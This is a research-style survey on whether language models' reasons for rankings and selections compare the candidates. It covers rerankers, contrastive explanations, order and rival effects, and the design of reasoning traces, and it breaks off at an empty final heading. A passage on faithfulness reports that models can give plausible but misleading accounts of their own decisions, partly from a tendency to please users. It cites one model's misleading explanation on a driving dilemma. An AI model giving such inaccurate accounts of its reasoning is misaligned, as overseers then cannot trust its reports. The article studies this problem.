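# Pointwise rationales for listwise decisions: do language models' reasons for a ranking compare the candidates?

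## How language models rank candidates and give reasons

Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can rank a set of items or select a few of them. Developers use them to reorder search results, and employers can use them to screen job applicants. Each item is a *candidate*, and a ranking or selection that the model makes when given several candidates at once is a *listwise decision*. The model can also write out its reasons, called a *rationale*, before or after the decision. A difficulty arises when the decision concerns the whole set but the rationale discusses one candidate at a time.

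Suppose a consumer office uses an agent, a language model that carries out tasks on its own, to handle complaints. The agent receives five complaints, A to E, and may pursue two. It picks B and D and sends its supervisor one favourable paragraph about each. It writes that B has full documentation and involves a large financial loss, and that D involves a clear breach of the rules and a vulnerable customer.

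Even if both paragraphs are accurate, the supervisor cannot tell why B and D won. Complaint A may be just as fully documented. Complaint E may involve a larger loss that the agent misread, and the two paragraphs would not reveal the mistake. The supervisor also cannot tell how close C came to winning, or whether the agent held all five complaints to the same standard. Each paragraph is a *pointwise rationale*, which discusses only one candidate. A *comparative rationale* for B would compare it with at least one *rival*, which is any other candidate in the same decision.

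### Pointwise, pairwise, setwise and listwise ranking

The vocabulary comes from document search, where a quick first pass fetches perhaps a hundred documents and a *reranker* then improves their order. *Re$^3$Rank* (2026) notes that researchers commonly classify rerankers by how many candidates they compare at once.

A *pointwise* reranker scores each document alone. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Podolak, Perić and colleagues, 2025) reprints a typical prompt, which gives the model one passage and one query and asks whether the passage answers the query, yes or no. A program then sorts the documents by a number taken from the model's probability for its answer. Only this program compares the documents. *Large Language Models are Effective Text Rankers with Pairwise Ranking Prompting* (2023) describes a version in which the score is 1 + p(Yes) when the model answers "Yes" and 1 − p(No) when it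 answers "No", so every document that gets a "Yes" ranks above every document that gets a "No". For the sort to work, a score of 1.8 has to mean the same thing for every document. This consistency is hard to achieve, and a ranking strictly needs only the documents' relative order.

In *pairwise* ranking, the model sees two passages in the prompt and chooses the more relevant one. A program then combines these choices into a full ranking. A hundred passages make 4,950 pairs, so practical systems use a sorting algorithm to skip most of them.

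In *setwise* ranking, the model picks the best candidate from a small set, and a sorting algorithm again combines the picks. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *More Efficient LLM Reranking with Whole-Pool, Setwise, Long-Context Language Models*, tested nine open models with up to 27 billion parameters. With sets of three passages and an efficient sort, the models needed about 123 comparisons to find the top ten of 100 documents. Li and colleagues also tried showing the model every remaining document and asking for the best and the worst, which gave a complete ranking in 50 comparisons. *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking* (2025) uses the term "setwise" slightly differently, for prompting a model to return a subset of relevant documents from a candidate set, which is close to what the complaints agent does.

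In *listwise* ranking, the model receives a numbered group of candidates and outputs an order such as [3], [1], [2]. *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* (2023) proposed this method for ChatGPT and GPT-4, without intermediate relevance scores. The models of the time could not process 100 passages at once, so the method moved a window of 20 passages up the list in steps of ten. The final ranking of 100 can therefore include pairs of passages that started far apart and never appeared in the same prompt.

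### The form of the rationale

The way a model ranks does not determine the kind of explanation it gives. In *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods*, Saha, Majumdar and Mitra (2022) classify explanations, too, as pointwise, pairwise or listwise. A pointwise explanation accounts for one document's score, and a pairwise explanation accounts for why one document ranks above or below another. A listwise explanation covers the top of the ranking as a whole. It might be a short list of search terms that, when given to a simple word-matching formula, produces an order similar to the complicated model's.

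A listwise decision can come with pointwise rationales, as it did with the complaints agent. The reverse can happen when a pointwise system scores each document alone and a user afterwards asks the model why one document outranks another. The answer will mention the other document, although no scoring call included both. A listwise decision can also come with no rationale. The chat prompt in *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* instructed the model to return the ranking without an explanation. More recent listwise rerankers, according to *Re$^3$Rank*, generate a chain of reasoning before the order. Text that a model writes before its answer is called a *reasoning trace*, and it also counts as a rationale. When all the candidates are in the prompt, the trace can compare them, but it doesn't have to.

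### Fact and foil

Studies of how people explain things give a reason to expect rationales for a ranking to compare the candidates. In *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) draw on this work and illustrate it with a hiring decision. Someone asks why a firm hired Person X. The event to be explained, X's hiring, is called the *fact*. A complete answer would include everything that led to it, including that X has a relevant degree, has experience and applied for the job. That is far more than the person asking wants to hear, and the question alone does not settle what to leave out.

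A *contrastive explanation* answers a narrower question, "why P, rather than Q?", where Q is the *foil*, the alternative that did not happen. An explanation of why the firm hired X rather than not hiring X leaves out X's application, because the firm could only have rejected X if X had applied. An explanation of why the firm hired X rather than another candidate, Y, also leaves out X's degree if Y has one, and gives only what distinguishes X from Y. In a listwise decision, the foil that matters is usually a particular rival.

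The complaints agent's paragraph about B explains, perhaps well, why the agent would pursue B rather than leave it alone. A supervisor who knows that there was room for only two complaints more likely wants to know why the agent chose B rather than A, C or E. If all five customers kept their receipts, B's full documentation is a good reason to pursue it but doesn't explain that choice. Jacovi and colleagues warn that the foil a reader has in mind may not be the one that the explanation addresses.

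Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, give the example of the bank robber Willie Sutton, who said he robbed banks because that was where the money was. His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the person asking wanted to know why he robbed banks at all. In their experiment, about 50 people read 15 short vignettes and chose which contrast the person asking "why" had in mind. Their choices correlated most strongly (0.82) with what another group, knowing the outcome, thought could have happened instead. Four language models did the same task. Llama 3.1 70B chose the contrast people chose most often in 12 of the 15 vignettes and GPT-5.2 in 10, while two models with seven billion parameters did so in 6 and 5. The models only picked one of three options, so the experiment tested how they interpret a why-question but not how they would answer one.

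When there are only two options, people often contrast them without being asked to. Paranjape, Michael and colleagues (2021), in *Prompting Contrastive Explanations for Commonsense Reasoning Tasks*, had ten annotators answer 100 commonsense questions and explain their answers, with no instructions about the form of the explanation. The annotators explicitly contrasted the two options in 76% of the examples from one question set and 64% from the other. For instance, to explain why someone who wanted a sweeter snack ate the raisins and left the peanuts, it is enough to say that raisins are sweet and peanuts are salty. On this account, a good contrastive explanation points to a difference between the chosen option (the fact) and the rejected one (the foil), not just to an attractive attribute of the fact. The foil is obvious when a question has only two answers, but each candidate in a list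 of five has four rivals, and the writer has to decide which of them to mention.

### Plausible reasons and faithful reasons

A rationale can name the right rival and still be wrong about why the model made its choice. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes *plausibility*, how convincing an explanation is to people, from *faithfulness*, how accurately it reflects the reasoning that produced the model's output. Suppose the agent chose complaint B because it was near the top of the list. A rationale citing B's documentation and large loss would be plausible, and every fact in it could be correct, but it would not be faithful.

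Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that models' explanations of their own outputs tend to be highly plausible but questionably faithful. They reason that a model has no access to the internal process that produced its answer, and that it generates the explanation the same way it generates any other text. Asking for an explanation may also change the decision being explained, and a model that tends to please its user or make things up can give a coherent but false account.

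Models' explanations seem to carry real information about their behaviour in general, but an individual explanation can still mislead. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other models were 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points more accurate at predicting a model's behaviour when they could read its explanations. For the best models, reading the explanations corrected about a third of the predictions that would otherwise have been wrong. In the same experiments, however, Claude Opus 4.5 gave a highly misleading explanation on a dilemma about swerving and pedestrians.

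Testing faithfulness usually means intervening on the input. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) sets out a simple version. The experimenter inserts something, call it Δ, into the prompt and records two facts:

- influence: I = 1 if the decision changes, and 0 if it does not;
- mention: M = 1 if the explanation cites Δ, and 0 if it does not.

A faithful explanation cites Δ exactly when Δ changed the decision, and the correlation between I and M over a whole dataset gives a score. For a ranking, Δ could be a sentence added to a rival's text. But rankings can vary between runs, so if the order changes after an edit, the edit may not have caused the change. When GPT-4 ranked the same passages twice in *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?*, the two orders scored about 82 on a measure of overlap where 100 means identical. That was in 2023, and newer models may be steadier.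 Herrewijnen and colleagues raise the same objection to single-run tests generally. Since nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, every such test is a proxy, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes validating these proxies as an open problem.

### Three documents about the Alexa Skills Kit

*Reason-to-Rank* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025), a paper about training small rerankers on the rankings and reasons of larger ones, includes an example in which the same three documents receive both kinds of rationale. The query is for a definition of the Alexa Skills Kit, Amazon's toolkit for adding functions, or "skills", to its voice assistant. Under a "direct relevance" prompt, the model reads the documents one by one, looks for an explicit answer in each, ranks them and gives reasons. Under a "comparison" prompt, it compares the documents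 and explains why one might be more relevant than another. The table paraphrases the printed texts and reasons.

| Document | Printed text | Reason under the direct prompt | Reason under the comparison prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Designers, developers and brands can build skills with the kit and reach millions of customers | Explains the kit comprehensively, including its purpose, functionality and examples of use | Defines the kit clearly but lacks the added context and examples of Document 2 |
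| 2 | The kit is a collection of self-service APIs, tools, documentation and code samples for adding skills | Directly defines the kit and explains its purpose and functionality | Gives the most detailed and relevant information, including examples of companies that use the kit |
| 3 | Almost word for word the sentence in Document 2 | Defines the kit clearly and mentions that the code runs in the cloud | Less comprehensive than Documents 1 and 2, with less detail on purpose and functionality |

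With the direct prompt, the model ranked the documents 1, 2, 3. It praised all three in nearly the same terms, and apart from the word "comprehensive" for Document 1, its reasons would fit equally well if Documents 1 and 2 were swapped. With the comparison prompt, the model ranked them 2, 1, 3, which is the order Ji and colleagues give as correct.

The better order can't be attributed to comparison alone, because the two prompts differ in their criteria as well as in the kind of reason requested. The direct prompt gave priority to clear, explicit definitions, while the criteria in the comparison prompt were comprehensiveness, relevance and accuracy. This is also a single illustrative example, and Ji and colleagues did not have human readers evaluate the explanations. The example does show that pointwise reasons can accompany an order without giving a reader much help in reconstructing it.

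Pointwise reasons work better in another example from the same paper, where the query is how insulin regulates blood sugar. The direct reason for the stronger document is that it addresses exactly this question. The direct reason for the weaker one is that it mentions insulin briefly and focuses mostly on the interplay of hormones. Neither reason mentions the other document, but a reader could guess the order from the two together because one of them describes a fault in its document. The complaints agent's supervisor can't infer an order this way, having received paragraphs only about the winners.

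### Four questions about a rationale

To judge the reasons a model gives for a listwise decision, we have to ask four separate questions, and a good answer to one does not guarantee a good answer to the next. The Alexa example shows how the questions differ.

1. Do the rationales mention rivals? The *mention rate* is the share of rationales that name or clearly refer to at least one. It is none out of three under the direct prompt and three out of three under the comparison prompt, which explicitly asked for comparisons.
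2. Do the stated comparisons match the order? *Order agreement* is the share of claims that one candidate is better overall than another which fit the order produced, and *pair coverage* is the share of the relevant pairs that the rationale compares at all. The comparison reasons do well on both: they cover all three pairs, and they fit the order 2, 1, 3 throughout.
3. Are the comparisons true of the candidates' texts? Here the example is shakier. The model placed Document 2 above Document 3 for its greater detail, although the printed sentences are almost identical. The difference may lie in parts of the documents that Ji and colleagues did not print. The two sets of reasons also sit awkwardly together, since one credits Document 1 with examples and the other faults it for lacking the examples in Document 2.
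4. Did the stated reasons affect the choice? No amount of reading can settle this. Someone would have to delete the company examples from Document 2, run the ranking again, and do so often enough to tell the effect of the deletion from the model's ordinary variation.

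## Why reasons about single candidates do not explain an order

We can state the problem with the complaints agent's paragraphs formally. Let q be the task, d a candidate and D the set of all candidates. The claims in a pointwise rationale depend only on q and d, so we write them as r(q, d). The candidate's rank also depends on D, so we write it as rank(d, q, D).

Suppose B appears in two different sets. In the first, the other four complaints lack documents and concern small sums, and B comes first. In the second, the other four have equally good documents and concern larger sums, and B comes last. The agent could truthfully give the same reason, word for word, in both sets: B has full documentation and concerns a loss of €5,000. Since the same r(q, B) goes with first place and with last place, it *underdetermines* the order, and no rule can recover the rank from r(q, B) alone. Adding more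 facts about B would not help, because every fact about B is the same in both sets.

This argument concerns the content of a rationale, not how the model reached its decision. It doesn't apply to a superlative such as "the best documented", which compares a candidate with every rival without naming one. It also doesn't apply when the decision needs no comparison. If the office pursued every complaint above €1,000, the size of B's loss would fully explain why the agent pursued B.

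### A worked example with three news articles

A numerical version of the argument comes from ter Hoeve, Schuth and colleagues (2018), in *Faithfully Explaining Rankings in a News Recommender System*. Suppose a program scores each article on three features:

score = 0.2$x_0$ + 0.3$x_1$ + 0.5$x_2$

The features $x_0$ and $x_1$ can take any value from 0 to 1, but $x_2$ only ranges from 0.6 to 1. Three articles, $d_0$, $d_1$ and $d_2$, come out in that order. The middle one scores somewhere between 0.7 and 0.8, and the scores of the other two break down like this:

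| | From $x_0$ | From $x_1$ | From $x_2$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $d_0$ (first) | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| $d_2$ (last) | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Difference | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.45 |

The largest part of $d_0$'s score comes from $x_2$, so $x_2$ is the pointwise explanation for why $d_0$ ranks first. But lowering $x_2$ to its minimum of 0.6 only reduces $d_0$'s score to 0.8, which is still higher than $d_1$'s. Lowering $x_1$ to 0 reduces $d_0$'s score to 0.7, and $d_1$ overtakes it. The listwise explanation is therefore $x_1$, the feature that could have changed $d_0$'s place.

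$x_2$ also contributes the most to the score of the last article, $d_2$, but moving $x_2$ through its whole range only takes the score from 0.5 to 0.7, and $d_2$ stays last. Raising $x_1$ to 1 would increase the score to 0.85 and move $d_2$ to second place. The pointwise method gives $x_2$ as the reason for both the first article and the last because every article has an $x_2$ of at least 0.6, just as all five customers might have kept their receipts.

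ter Hoeve and colleagues add that comparing articles in pairs would fail for similar reasons. Their numbers don't seem to bear this out. If we compare $d_0$ with $d_1$ and ask which single feature could reverse the pair, the answer is $x_1$, as in the listwise explanation. If we compare $d_0$ with $d_2$, no single feature could reverse the pair, since even without $x_1$ the first article still leads by 0.7 to 0.55. A comparison between two candidates can explain a place in the list, but only with the right foil, which here is the nearest competitor.

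LISTEN, a method built for the news service Blendle, changes an article's feature values and checks how far the ranking moves. Its designers considered explanations of the form "A is above B, C and D because…" but rejected them as too cluttered. LISTEN instead reports only the main causes of an article's position, and a developer can map each cause to a stock sentence. That sentence would not mention any other article, even though LISTEN found the cause by testing the whole list. The wording of a reason therefore doesn't show whether the candidates were compared. Readers' behaviour may not show it either, since Blendle's users did not behave significantly differently when LISTEN's explanations replaced manually written ones.

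### Measuring a reason by its effect on the order

Heuss, de Rijke and Anand (2024), in *RankingSHAP*, give a more general recipe for turning a pointwise explanation into a listwise one. They start from SHAP, a widely used way of dividing credit for a model's output among its input features. To find the credit due to feature i, SHAP compares the output with and without i, for every combination S of the other features, and takes a weighted average:

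$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} w_S \,[\,v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\,], \qquad w_S = \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}$$

Here n is the number of features, and v(S) is the model's output when the features in S keep their values and values from background data replace the rest. In ordinary SHAP, v(S) is the score of one document, so the explanation leaves out the other documents.

RankingSHAP masks the same features in every document at once, so that a masked feature no longer influences the order. It also replaces the score with a measure of how closely the new order matches the original. One such measure is *Kendall's tau*, the number of document pairs that keep their order minus the number that switch, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for an identical order and −1 for a reversed one. In a list of three, swapping two neighbours preserves two pairs and reverses one, which gives 1/3.

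Kendall's tau gives a swap at the bottom of a list the same weight as a swap at the top. LISTEN uses a coefficient that gives more weight to the top. In a list of three articles, it falls to 0 if the first two swap and to 0.5 if the last two do. Heuss and colleagues also suggest measuring how far one document moves, or how much the top k changes. The complaints agent could pursue only two cases, so the natural measure for it is whether a complaint enters or leaves the top two. A feature that only reorders the other three would get no credit under that measure, but would get some under Kendall's tau.

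They use a simulated recruitment example to show that the size of the credit matters too. Two models rank job candidates, one favouring graduates of certain universities and the other using the university only to make grades from different grading systems comparable. For both models, a list of the two most important features would probably contain the university and whether the candidate meets the job's requirements. Only the amounts of credit show that the biased model gives more weight to the university than to the requirements.

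RankingSHAP was designed for rankers that represent each document as a row of numbers, and it does not check a language model's prose. But it does give such prose a precise meaning. If an agent writes that B won because of its documentation, the listwise version of the claim is that B would rank lower without it.

### When separate scores are enough

One objection is that people often compare things by scoring each one separately. A teacher can mark thirty essays one by one, then use the marks to pick the best. Similarly, if a model scores every candidate separately on one shared scale, a reader can work out any comparison from the scores, so the model doesn't need to state it.

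The objection is right when four conditions hold:

1. The order is the one that sorting by score would give. Neither the rivals nor the layout of the prompt affects it.
2. The same reason earns the same credit whichever candidate it applies to.
3. The reader can see the scores and reasons of the losers as well as the winners.
4. The scale is fine enough to separate the candidates, or there is a stated rule for ties.

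The news example meets all four conditions if the service publishes the full breakdown for every article. A reader can then subtract one row from another and find that $x_1$ accounts for 0.30 of the 0.45 difference between the first article and the last. The reader can learn this only by combining explanations of different articles. The underdetermination argument therefore applies to a reason given alone, but not to a complete set of reasons on a common scale.

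The objection requires something weaker than calibration in the usual sense, where 80% of the documents with a score of 0.8 turn out to be relevant. Halving every score would destroy calibration without changing the order.

The complaints agent fails the third condition because its supervisor received paragraphs about the winners only. Prose reasons without numbers usually fail the fourth as well. A developer could fix both problems by asking for a score and a breakdown for every complaint. No report format can guarantee the first condition, though. It holds by construction when a program sorts the scores from a pointwise reranker. But a language model that reads all the candidates and writes out an order may not behave as though it were sorting fixed scores, so we have to test whether it does.

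### Whether models' scores agree with their comparisons

One test is to have the same model score candidates separately and then compare them directly. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) did this with models judging other models' answers to 580 questions. Each judge scored every answer alone from 1 to 5. It also compared answers in pairs, once in each order, and differing verdicts counted as a tie. The *conflict ratio* is the share of about 10,800 pairs in which the scores and the comparison disagree. It was 23.32% for Llama-3.1-70B, 27.95% for GPT-4o and 36.65% for the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B.

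These figures include some fairly minor conflicts. If two answers both score 4 and the judge prefers one of them, the pair counts as a conflict, even though a five-point scale may be too coarse to express the preference. Wang and colleagues think coarseness is the main problem. They instead have the judge score out of 100, and average over the probabilities it gives to each possible score. This reduced the ratio by about a third for Llama-3.1-70B, to 14.89%, and by about a fifth for GPT-4o, to 22.60%. Some of the remaining conflicts may be pairs that the judge called ties, because two finely graded scores are rarely equal.

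A model's comparisons can also contradict one another. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no scores could reproduce its verdicts. When GPT-4o judged sets of five answers, 24.33% of the sets contained some kind of contradiction, compared with 15.22% when Llama-3.1-70B was the judge. Most contradictions involved ties, such as when a judge calls A equal to B and B equal to C but prefers A to C.

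The second large check separates easy comparisons from hard ones. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) used 13 models as judges of six answers to each of 650 questions. The six answers came from models of clearly different ability in the easy version, and all from one model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, in the hard version. Each judge scored every answer twice, and the researchers checked whether the answer with the higher average also won when the judge compared the two directly.

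GPT-5-Chat was the most consistent judge in both versions, but its consistency rate fell from 77.7% on the easy answers to 41.5% on the hard ones. Gemini-2.5-Pro fell from 68.5% to 32.5%, and the lowest rate on the hard answers was 20.2%. A coin toss at 50% is the wrong baseline for these rates because the judges could also declare a tie. If equal average scores counted as inconsistent, similar answers would lower the rate even for a sensible judge.

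Feng and colleagues suspect that separate scoring relies on a poorly calibrated sense of quality. But the comparisons were also unstable. On the hard answers, GPT-5-Chat gave incompatible verdicts on 43.6% of pairs when the two answers swapped places. The disagreement therefore shows that the scores can't replace the comparisons, but not which method is at fault. This is a problem for the objection, because selections depend on close cases. The supervisor can easily see why a strong complaint beat a hopeless one. The difficult question is why the second choice beat the third, and separate scores are least reliable in such close cases.

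One possible cause, proposed by Feng and colleagues, is that a judge's criteria shift with the pair of answers it is comparing. This would violate the second condition, that the same reason always earns the same credit. They had a model write out its criteria once for each question and apply them to every pair. This reduced the instability under swapping by 16.1% and the departures from a consistent overall order by 11.0%. Shifting criteria may therefore explain some of the instability and inconsistency, but most of both remained when the criteria were fixed in advance. The judges in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger models may do better.

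### Adding or removing a rival

Disagreement between scores and comparisons is indirect evidence, because noise in either could produce it. Changing the set of candidates and checking how the remaining ones are ranked gives stronger evidence. A listwise decision could depend on which other candidates are present and on the order in which the prompt presents them, neither of which r(q, d) includes. A clean test changes one of these and holds the other fixed.

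If a model ranks candidates by fixed scores, adding a candidate C can change its top choice from A to C, but not from A to B. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) notes that someone who chooses A from {A, B} and B from {A, B, C} can't be following any fixed order of preference. Economists call the requirement that C not affect the choice between A and B the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) describes a way to test it on language models. The judge ranks A, B and C, then A, B and D, with A and B in the same positions in the prompt both times. If the order of A and B reverses between the two rankings, the third answer is the only thing in the prompt that has changed.

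Removing an option seems to change how models order the others. In *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking* (2024), models ranked the four options of multiple-choice questions, then ranked them again with one option missing. The order of the other three changed substantially when the correct answer was removed, and less, but still noticeably, when a wrong answer was removed. Some of this could come from ordinary variation between runs, or from the change in position of the options listed after the missing one.

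*Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) gives clearer evidence that a rival's content matters. The experiment added a third applicant to a choice between two, using models of the same period, including GPT-3.5. When the newcomer was worse in every respect than only one of the original two, the models chose that one of the two more often. When the newcomer was worse than both, their chances barely changed. The effect therefore depended on how the newcomer's qualifications compared with those of the other two, and not just on the length of the list. The favoured applicant's own qualifications were the same throughout, so a rationale that praised them would be equally true with and without the third applicant, and would leave out what had raised the applicant's chances.

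*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) describes a more recent, pre-registered test, meaning the experimenters fixed their analysis in advance. The model tested, Jev, chooses among options without writing text. Every kind of added option shifted the odds. On a set of bank customers' queries, adding an ordinary wrong option changed the top choice for 5–6% of items, and adding a paraphrase of an existing option changed it for 15%. On contested items, the rates were 14–16% and 31%.

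These percentages are an upper limit on reversals between the original options, because they may include cases in which the added option was chosen. Switching from an option to its own paraphrase hardly counts as a reversal. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 85.5% to 85.3–86.1%. So the added options mattered mostly in close cases, and accuracy alone would not have shown their influence.

Document reranking gives another reason to expect a candidate's rank to depend on its rivals. If two articles contain the same information, a reader who has one gains little from the other, so a good selection might rank the second lower than it would on its own merits. *Diagnosing LLM Reranker Behavior Under Fixed Evidence Pools* (Arat and Sefer, 2026) tests for this in 345 groups of eight news documents on a shared topic. Three models ranked each group, with instructions to consider only relevance.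 The comparison methods were BM25, which matches words, and MMR, which marks down documents that resemble those already chosen.

Only Llama 3.1 8B showed signs of favouring variety, and only in larger selections. Its top five documents shared slightly fewer words than BM25's (by 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1) and were less alike in meaning (by 0.029). GPT-5-mini chose more repetitive sets than both BM25 and MMR, and Qwen2.5 7B was in between. Llama's result is consistent with the model lowering a document because of the other candidates, but doesn't prove it. Arat and Sefer never changed the members of a group, and a model that scored each document alone could also happen to choose a varied set. Settling this would require deleting one of two near-duplicates and checking whether the other rises.

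Some designers of rerankers already assume that a document's judged relevance depends on the documents shown with it. *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking* defines a document's relevance as the probability that a model judges it relevant, averaged over all the small batches in which it could appear. Averaging would have little point if the model's judgment were the same in every batch. The average gives each document a single score that a program can sort, which partly restores the calibrated-score objection. But the score describes how a document compares with typical rivals, and a user who asks about a particular decision wants to know how it compared with the rivals in that decision.

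### Changing only the order of presentation

The other test reorders the same candidates. Seo (2026), in *When the Judge Acts*, asked models to choose the best of three or four generated images for each of 300 prompts, and showed every set in three orders. Qwen3-VL-4B picked the first image in 48.8% of cases, where an even spread would give 27.8%. Reordering the images changed its choice for 59.7% of the prompts. The model ran without random sampling, so chance variation between runs doesn't explain the changes. In one example, a picture of a Chilean family lunch, it chose the first image every time, although human raters had scored the three images 0, 0.5 and 0.83. A larger model with eight billion parameters showed almost no such bias.

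Similar effects appear when models choose between texts. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) re-analysed choices between a human-written and a model-written description of the same product, research paper or film. Every pair appeared in both orders. Across 27 runs with older models such as GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, the model chose the same position both times for between 8% and 84% of items, with a median of 40%. Some runs favoured the first text and others the second.

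Long lists seem to make the problem worse. Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Overwhelmed by Choice*, gave mostly open models between 5 and 160 options with exactly one correct answer. With 80 options, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4-mini chose disproportionately from the start of the list, and this tendency grew with the length of the list. Lin and colleagues also kept the wrong options fixed and inserted the correct one at different points. The later it appeared, the less often Llama-3.1-8B chose it, and the more often the model stayed with the wrong option it had preferred before the insertion. With 160 options, combining answers from several shuffled orders raised the same model's accuracy by roughly 20 percentage points. Splitting the list into small groups helped about as much, though that also reduces the number of options in each comparison.

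In the same experiments, the correct answer's lead over its strongest rival shrank as the list grew, mainly because the probability of the correct answer fell. Fixed scores could produce a similar result, because a longer list divides the probability among more options and is more likely to contain a strong wrong answer. The insertion experiment is better evidence that an option's score depends on its rivals, because the set of options stayed the same and only the position of one of them changed.

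Shuffling does less harm, on average, to rerankers trained to order whole lists. In *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias*, Qiao, Huang and colleagues (2026) moved the relevant passage through positions 1 to 20 and found that existing rerankers did worse when it came late. When they shuffled the passages for ten standard search tasks, the average quality score of one reranker, RankZephyr, fell from 51.1 to 49.8 out of 100. A model they trained to ignore position lost only 0.4 points, but it did slightly worse than RankZephyr when the relevant passage was among the first three. These averages can hide larger changes for individual documents, whose placement a rationale has to explain.

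Part of the cause may be how these models process text. *One Pass, Any Order* (2026) attributes order effects to the way the models encode position and to *causal attention*, which lets each part of a prompt draw on what came before it but not on what comes after. Even when all the candidates are in one prompt, the model can process the fifth in light of the first four but processes the first without information about any of the others. *ResRank* (2026) gives the same explanation for a reranker that did best when the first search had put likely passages at the top, worse with a random order and worst with a reversed one. This explanation is probably incomplete, because Lin and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B favoured the early options in a list of 80 even though it spread its attention fairly evenly over them.

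The two kinds of dependence can also interact. In the test of Jev, the effect of adding an option similar to an existing one varied with its place in the list. But they affect rationales differently. If complaint C's presence tipped the choice from A to B, a comparative rationale can include that fact. Mentioning more rivals would not make the rationale faithful, however, if B won because of its place in the prompt.

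Repeating a decision in several orders can help tell these cases apart. Seo's smaller model made the same choice in all three orders for 121 of the 300 prompts, and those choices were clearly better than random. On the other 179 prompts, its choices were slightly worse than random, so there was little image-based preference for a rationale to explain. The check doesn't suit every model, though. Discarding the larger model's inconsistent choices mostly removed good ones.

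## How ranking systems produce their rationales

Developers get rationales from ranking models in several ways. Some ask for a reason beside each item in the output. Others have the model write a reasoning trace and then a ranking, or give it an existing ranking to justify. Developers have mostly measured how well these systems rank documents, not how often their rationales compare candidates. Any account of how a design affects the rationales is therefore an inference from its prompts, training and length limits.

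### One reason for each candidate

The simplest way to get rationales is to specify an output format. The developer gives the model all the candidates and asks for a structured answer, with one field for each candidate's identifier and another for the reason. The complaints agent's two paragraphs could have come from such a format. The agent read all five complaints, but the format would have had fields for "why B" and "why D", and none for "why D and not C". The agent could still have mentioned C in D's field, but a favourable paragraph about D would have been enough to fill it.

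Comparing every pair also takes more text, because 20 candidates need only 20 single-candidate reasons but make 190 pairs. However, 19 comparisons are enough to imply the whole order if each explains why a candidate beat the one directly below it and the model's preferences are consistent. Explaining a selection may take even fewer. The supervisor would learn a lot from one sentence on why D, the weaker of the two winners, beat C, the strongest of the losers.

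Some systems can only produce pointwise rationales. *ReasonRank* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compares its reranker with Rank1, which writes a separate trace for each passage and scores the passage by the probability that the trace's final word is "true" or "false". Rank1 reads only one passage at a time, so any comparison with the others would be a guess. It also took 2 to 2.7 times as long as a ReasonRank model of the same size, which reads 20 passages at once and writes one trace for the group.

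### Reasoning first, then ranking

ReasonRank is one of several recent rerankers that write a trace and then an order. They were designed for searches in which the useful passage doesn't resemble the query. *A Survey of Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (Wei, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone asking whether boiled seawater is drinkable. The useful passage explains what happens to dissolved salt when water boils, and the model has to work out how that answers the question. Working this out involves the query and one passage, so a trace can serve its main purpose without comparing passages.

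The prompts for these rerankers differ in what they specify about the trace. *REARANK* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) prompts its model to "analyze EACH passage individually", evaluating how well it addresses the query and noting specific relevant information. The model must then give only the final ranking, and the prompt doesn't instruct it to write down any comparison it makes before ranking. The traces printed in the paper mostly go through the passages one at a time, as instructed.

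ReasonRank's prompt does not specify what the reasoning trace should contain. The model learned what to write by imitating DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, which had ranked lists of up to 20 passages. Liu and colleagues instructed DeepSeek-R1 to return only the ranking, without explaining it, and used the reasoning it generated beforehand as the training trace. These traces were therefore the model's working rather than explanations for a reader. Neither model's prompt asks for comparisons or rules them out.

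A third reranker, Rank-K, has 32 billion parameters and also learned from DeepSeek-R1. *Stop Overthinking* (Liu and Li, 2026) describes Rank-K's traces as reasoning about each passage, then grouping and partly ordering the passages, and finally assembling the full list. A partial order might put passages A and B above C without deciding between A and B. When the model orders the groups, it can explain why one ranks below another. But if it puts six passages in a group called "partly relevant", it may never give a reason for their order within the group.

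Length limits leave little room for comparisons. During training, Liu and colleagues capped ReasonRank's output at 3,072 tokens (words or word fragments). For 20 passages, that is about 150 tokens per passage, or 16 for each of the 190 possible pairs. REARANK's responses reached about 850 tokens in training, or roughly 43 per passage and fewer than five per pair. At these lengths, a model could compare neighbouring passages but not every pair.

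Liu and Li trained Rank-K to write shorter traces. They had the model rank each set of passages 16 times, kept the traces that were shorter than average and led to a ranking of at least average quality, and trained the model on the shortest of these. When the passages came from a keyword search, the average output fell from 2,100 tokens to 1,322 with almost no loss of ranking quality. Some of the lost text was repetition, such as when the model swapped two passages and then swapped them back. Liu and Li do not report whether the shorter traces also compare fewer candidates.

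### Reasons for an order fixed in advance

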